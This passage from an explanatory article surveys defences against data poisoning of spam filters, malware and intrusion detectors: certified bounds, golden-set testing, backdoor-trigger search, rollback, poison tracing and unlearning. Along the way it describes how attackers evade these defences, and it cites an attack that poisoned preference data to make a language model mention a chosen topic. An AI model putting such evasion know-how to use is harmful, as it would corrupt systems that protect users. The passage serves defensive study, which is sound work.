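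On the same kind of photographs, analysing ten models this way gave a median bound up to 26.5% higher than analysing 1,000 models with the old calculation. That would remove much of the computation. However, the main results apply to an idealised neural network of infinite width, and they cover changed labels but not new examples.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the bound by using each example to train several models in a structured way. Such gains may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition aggregation with a learner that makes the best use of its data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

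*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) instead certifies ordinary training without splitting the data. Such calculations can become enormous. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier exact method based on integer programming could handle only a few hundred training examples.

### Fifty-five examples against a flood

A bound of 55 is small compared with the floods of false reports that Gmail received. If the models kept splitting 72% to 28%, as in the example, tolerating 5,000 poisoned reports would take about 22,700 models. A provider with a billion training messages could give each model 44,000 of them, which is plenty for a simple word-counting filter, but it would have to run all 22,700 on every incoming message.

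The bound also applies to honest reports. If the 250 models vote 180 to 70 that a new phishing message is harmless, the first 54 honest reports can't change that verdict. Like the running-average detector, this defense slows learning from honest data as well as slowing attackers.

The bound applies to all the poison in the training set, however slowly it arrived, so it also matters how much old data a filter keeps when it retrains. In this case, a filter that keeps a year of data can tolerate 55 poisoned examples over the whole year, while one that trains only on the past week can tolerate 55 every week. Neither figure helps an operator whose models influence which data they receive next. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) addresses part of this problem by certifying learners against attackers who watch the training and adapt.

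### Counting accounts instead of reports

An operator could make floods less effective by putting all of an account's reports in the same part of the training data, so that they reach only one model. The 180-to-70 verdict would then hold against 55 hostile accounts, even if each sent thousands of reports.

*FLCert* (2022) protects federated learning, in which many people's devices help train a shared model without handing over their data. One version assigns each participant to a group by a hash of their user ID, trains a model for each group and lets the models vote. User IDs can't change after registration, so an attacker can't move an account to another group. An earlier paper, *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), used random groups and certified the correct label for 88% of handwritten digits with 20 malicious participants out of 1,000.

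Applying this to spam reports is an inference, but the mathematics should carry over. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the proof to any set of objects that an attacker might poison, as long as the part each object joins doesn't depend on the other objects, and an account can be such an object.

The result would still be weak against someone with many accounts. The spammer with 126 accounts from the earlier voting example would reach about 99 of the 250 groups by chance. About 71 of those would belong to the 180-vote majority, more than enough to overturn it in the worst case. The method would therefore work best alongside measures that make accounts harder to obtain.

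Grouping by reporting account would not help against padded spam, because the attacker sends the messages to honest users, who correctly report them from accounts in every group. Grouping by sender instead would help only if new sending addresses were hard to get, but botnets supply plenty of them.

### Bounds from differential privacy

Differential privacy hides any one person's data by adding random noise during training. In its simplest form, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. This also limits poisoning, since k people can change the probability by a factor of at most e^(kε). *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) uses this to prove a limit on the damage an attacker can do with a fixed number of poisoned items.

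*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) turns it into a bound counted in users. In the simplest case, a verdict survives any number of malicious users below

K = ln(F_A / F_B) / (2ε)

F_A and F_B are the model's confidence in the top class and the runner-up, averaged over the random choices made in training. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, an ε of 1 protects against one malicious user and an ε of 0.1 against ten. Protecting against 126 would require an ε below 0.009. Probably only a service with a very large number of users could add that much noise and still train a useful model. The proof also applies to the average over many possible training runs, whereas an operator normally deploys the model from one.

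Other privacy-based bounds apply only to overall accuracy, as *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) notes, so they don't guarantee the verdict on any particular message.

### Beyond the guarantee

A defence can also stop attacks larger than its bound covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a test that poisoned 10% of a set of data about which answers people prefer, to make a language model mention a chosen name or topic. For one target, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model but only 1.5% of the time against 20 models that voted on each word. The bound did not cover this attack because the poison could have reached every model, and ten flipped votes could tie even a unanimous vote.

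Each model received only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples. This may explain the result, since some attacks depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. But the attack wasn't designed to beat a group of models, and Koh and colleagues showed that designing an attack around the defense can make a large difference.

Comparable defence results from 2025 and 2026 for spam, malware or intrusion detection are hard to find, so SEVER's Enron figures from 2018 remain among the most relevant. Research on poisoning malware detectors has continued. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studies poisoning that exploits mismatches between antivirus software and the detectors trained on its labels. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attack whose poison had to resemble harmless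 programs. With 15% contamination, a simple detector missed over 80% of the chosen malware while working almost normally on other files. If that means 15% of a training set of 10,000 files, the attacker supplied 1,500 of them, whereas a vote among 250 models can guarantee a verdict against at most 125 poisoned files.

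## Testing a retrained model and recovering from poisoning

Some poisoned data will get past label audits and robust training, but the operator can still catch it before releasing the retrained model. Bursztein recommends comparing the new model with the old one and testing it on a golden set of trusted examples.

### Comparing old and new models

In a dark launch, the old and retrained models classify the same live traffic, but only the old model's verdicts take effect. In an A/B test, the retrained model's verdicts take effect for a fraction of the traffic, so the operator can also see how users react. In a backtest, the retrained model classifies stored items from the past.

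An attacker can interfere with an A/B test by using fake accounts to file complaints or withhold them. A backtest is misleading if the stored labels came from fake reports, because a model trained on those reports will match the labels and score well.

A dark launch needs no labels, but most disagreements between the old and new models are unrelated to an attack. Suppose the models disagree on 2,000 of a million messages, and 50 of those are bids from one company that the new model wrongly calls spam. A reviewer who reads 100 random disagreements will probably see two or three of the bids and may dismiss them as ordinary mistakes. Grouping the disagreements by sender would show 50 changed verdicts for one company.

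Slow poisoning can pass this test because each new model differs only slightly from the last. If an operator accepts any model that classifies less than 0.5% of traffic differently from its predecessor, 20 releases that each change 0.4% could together change 8%. Comparing the new model with one from several months ago would reveal the drift, but legitimate changes also accumulate, so reviewers would have more differences to check.

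### What a golden set can miss

If a model fails on a share f of all items, the chance that n random examples include no failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the operator needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

That is 299 examples for a failure rate of 1%, and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%.

Suppose a poisoned filter blocks all mail from one bank, and that mail makes up 0.1% of traffic. A random golden set of 2,000 messages will contain two of the bank's messages on average, and has a 13.5% chance of containing none. If the operator releases any filter that classifies at least 99% of the set correctly, it can make up to 20 mistakes, so blocking two of the bank's messages wouldn't by itself prevent the release.

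The operator can fix this by dividing the test set into groups, for example by sender, topic or file format, and requiring the model to pass the test for every group. The groups can be small if the poison causes errors on a large share of its target, as it did in the attack on prompt classifiers. If a filter blocks half of a bank's mail, there is a 97% chance that it will block at least one of five test messages from the bank. The same 2,000 examples could cover 400 groups of five, but only six groups of 300. At Gmail's published false positive rate of 0.05%, an unpoisoned filter would make about one mistake on 2,000 harmless messages, so a person could investigate every failure.

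An attacker can still choose a target that the operator didn't think of, such as a company founded last month. The operator should keep the test set private and add to it regularly. The operator should also check any example that comes from a user report, because the same fake reports could otherwise corrupt both the training data and the test set.

If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in ordinary traffic, f is zero and a random golden set of any size will miss the backdoor.

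### Looking for a hidden trigger

Spelter and colleagues planted backdoors in intrusion detectors using very little poisoned data, then tried to find and remove them. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset that describes each network connection with more than 80 measurements, such as its duration. They trained a neural network with five hidden layers to tell harmless connections from several kinds of attack. When they poisoned two measurements together, the network still classified about 97% of clean records correctly.

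Their search changes one measurement at a time in malicious records to find the smallest change that makes the detector classify most of the records as harmless. But even a clean detector is sensitive to some measurements, so the smallest change may not identify the poisoned one. In one poisoned detector, 20 other measurements needed a smaller change than the poisoned measurement.

The researchers therefore trained a second network, which they call a distilled baseline, to imitate the detector's normal behaviour using a small set of trusted records. They ran the same search on both networks and gave each measurement the score

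[d + a + √(d² + a²)] / 3

Here d is the difference between the two networks in the smallest change needed, and a is the difference in how often the changes worked. The researchers divided both by the largest difference they found for any measurement, so d and a range from 0 to 1.

Spelter and colleagues give scores for three poisoned measurements. Two each ranked first, with scores of 1.070 and 0.986. The third scored 0.889 and came second to an unpoisoned measurement that scored 0.914. They call the separation "unambiguous", which is too strong for the third case. Still, an investigator who checked the top two measurements in each case would have found the poisoned one all three times.

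Because of the division in the score, the measurement with the largest d gets a score of at least 0.67 even when the detector is clean. An investigator can use the ranking to decide where to look for a trigger, but a high score alone doesn't show that there is one.

To remove a backdoor without the original training data, the researchers switched off the neurons that reacted most to the trigger and then trained the network briefly on new, clean records. These are the results for brute-force attacks, such as repeated password guessing:

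| Poisoning rate | Attacks the trigger hid before the repair | Attacks it hid afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

The smallest amount of poison was only partly effective with this trigger, though some other triggers worked better at very low rates. The repair worked well except when the poisoning rate was 0.005%, the lowest rate at which this trigger hid every attack.

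All the tests used one dataset and one type of network. The method also needs some records that the attacker hasn't touched. A search that changes one measurement at a time could miss a trigger that needs several. The extra computing makes the method more suitable for periodic checks than for constant monitoring.

### Rolling back

If a poisoned model is already in use, the quickest repair is to restore an earlier version. Bursztein advises operators to prepare a way to delay or halt processing while they investigate, and to know in advance whom to call. An operator who keeps 32 daily versions can find the first one that gives the wrong verdict in about five tests by halving the range each time, provided the verdict changed only once. If the poisoning was slow, the first poisoned data may have arrived well before that version.

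If the poison stays in the data, a restored model will learn it again at the next retraining. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a complete repair, which restores the version from just before the attack and repeats all the later training with clean data. This gives the same model that training would have produced without the attack. The computation needed grows with the amount of training to repeat, and the operator has to know when the attack began and which data to leave out.

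Until that training is finished, the restored model lacks what the detector had learned about new attacks. Suppose a service receives 100,000 malicious files a day. Its current model misses 2,000 of them, including 300 because of the poison. A clean model from four weeks ago misses 5,000 because it doesn't recognise recent malware. Rolling back would let 3,000 more malicious files through each day. If the operator can describe the 300 files, keeping the current model and blocking them with a handwritten rule would be better. If the poison instead made the model block half of all harmless files, rolling back would clearly be worth it.

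The longer poison goes unnoticed, the more training a rollback discards. An attacker might plant obvious poison to provoke a rollback, hoping that the older model won't recognise their latest malware. Deleting data can also be risky, as Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) showed with a poisoning attack that takes effect only when the operator removes some of the training data.

### Tracing the responsible data

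To retrain without the poison, an operator needs to know which examples are poisoned. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, work backwards from a single wrong verdict:

1. Estimate how forgetting each training example would change the model's weights, and sort the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
2. Make a copy of the model that has approximately forgotten one cluster, by training it to favour no class on those examples.
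3. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong verdict as the original, clear that cluster of suspicion.
4. Split the remaining examples and repeat until no more can be cleared.

In one test on images, the model gave the wrong class a probability of about 91%. Removing the influence of a clean cluster of training data raised this to 98%, while removing the influence of the poisoned cluster lowered it to 0.1%.

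Shan and colleagues also tested the method on EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training files. It found 98.2% of the poisoned files in just under an hour, and 99.2% of the files it flagged were poisoned. Two older defences they adapted for the same job found 15% and none of the poisoned files. With 6,000 poisoned files, tracing at those rates would miss about 110 and wrongly flag about 50. The missed files may not matter much. In an image attack where tracing missed 3% of the poisoned examples, the attack worked almost as well without them.

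An attacker who knows about the tracing can try to hide the poison among harmless data, but in the tests this mostly weakened the attack. On a face-recognition model, adding 10,000 examples designed to make the clusters less distinct cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%, and 94% of the examples that the tracing flagged were still poisoned. The tracing also correctly classified a set of evasion attacks and ordinary mistakes as not caused by poisoning.

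However, tracing requires that somebody first notice a wrong verdict and that the operator has kept all the training data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that the method does less well when the training data are unbalanced, which is a concern for detectors that see few attacks among many harmless events. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could craft an error that makes the tracing blame an innocent data supplier, and they recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

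### Can a model forget poison?

A filter that counts words, such as SpamBayes, can remove the effect of attack messages exactly. If it was trained on 101 of them, subtracting them from its counts restores the old scores. In a neural network, all the examples influence the same weights, so the attack messages can't simply be subtracted. Retraining from scratch without the poison removes its influence but can take a lot of computation, so researchers have developed approximate "unlearning" methods that adjust the trained model instead.

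Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. None removed every kind of poison tested.

The results depended heavily on the attack. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 had reduced a classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But the same method usually failed against attacks that targeted particular images, even when it kept overall accuracy high. High accuracy after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that a targeted attack is gone. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples, removed much of the targeted poison from an image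 classifier. In the test with 1,250 poisoned images, however, it left the classifier no better than random guessing.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two explanations and support them with tests on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so undoing the change takes more training. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean data doesn't move them back.

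These tests assumed a complete list of the poisoned examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that with an incomplete list, even retraining from scratch can fail, because the model relearns the attack from the poisoned examples that remain. Existing unlearning methods get rapidly worse when the operator has identified less than 80% of the altered data, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026).

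*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for cases where the operator has identified only some of the bad examples. The method adds spare neurons to the network and trains it so that the effects of the known bad examples, and ideally of similar undiscovered ones, end up in those neurons, which the operator then deletes.

The researchers altered 1,000 training images by adding a trigger, swapping the labels of two classes, or changing labels at random. They then gave the repair method between 10% and 100% of the altered images. On average, the repaired model classified 81% of the altered images correctly, compared with 54% for a model retrained without the known altered images and 35% for the unrepaired model. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 90%.

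REM therefore looks better than retraining when an operator has found only some of the poison. But the tests used only images and didn't include the targeted attacks that had defeated earlier methods, so they are weak evidence that REM would repair a poisoned spam filter or malware detector.
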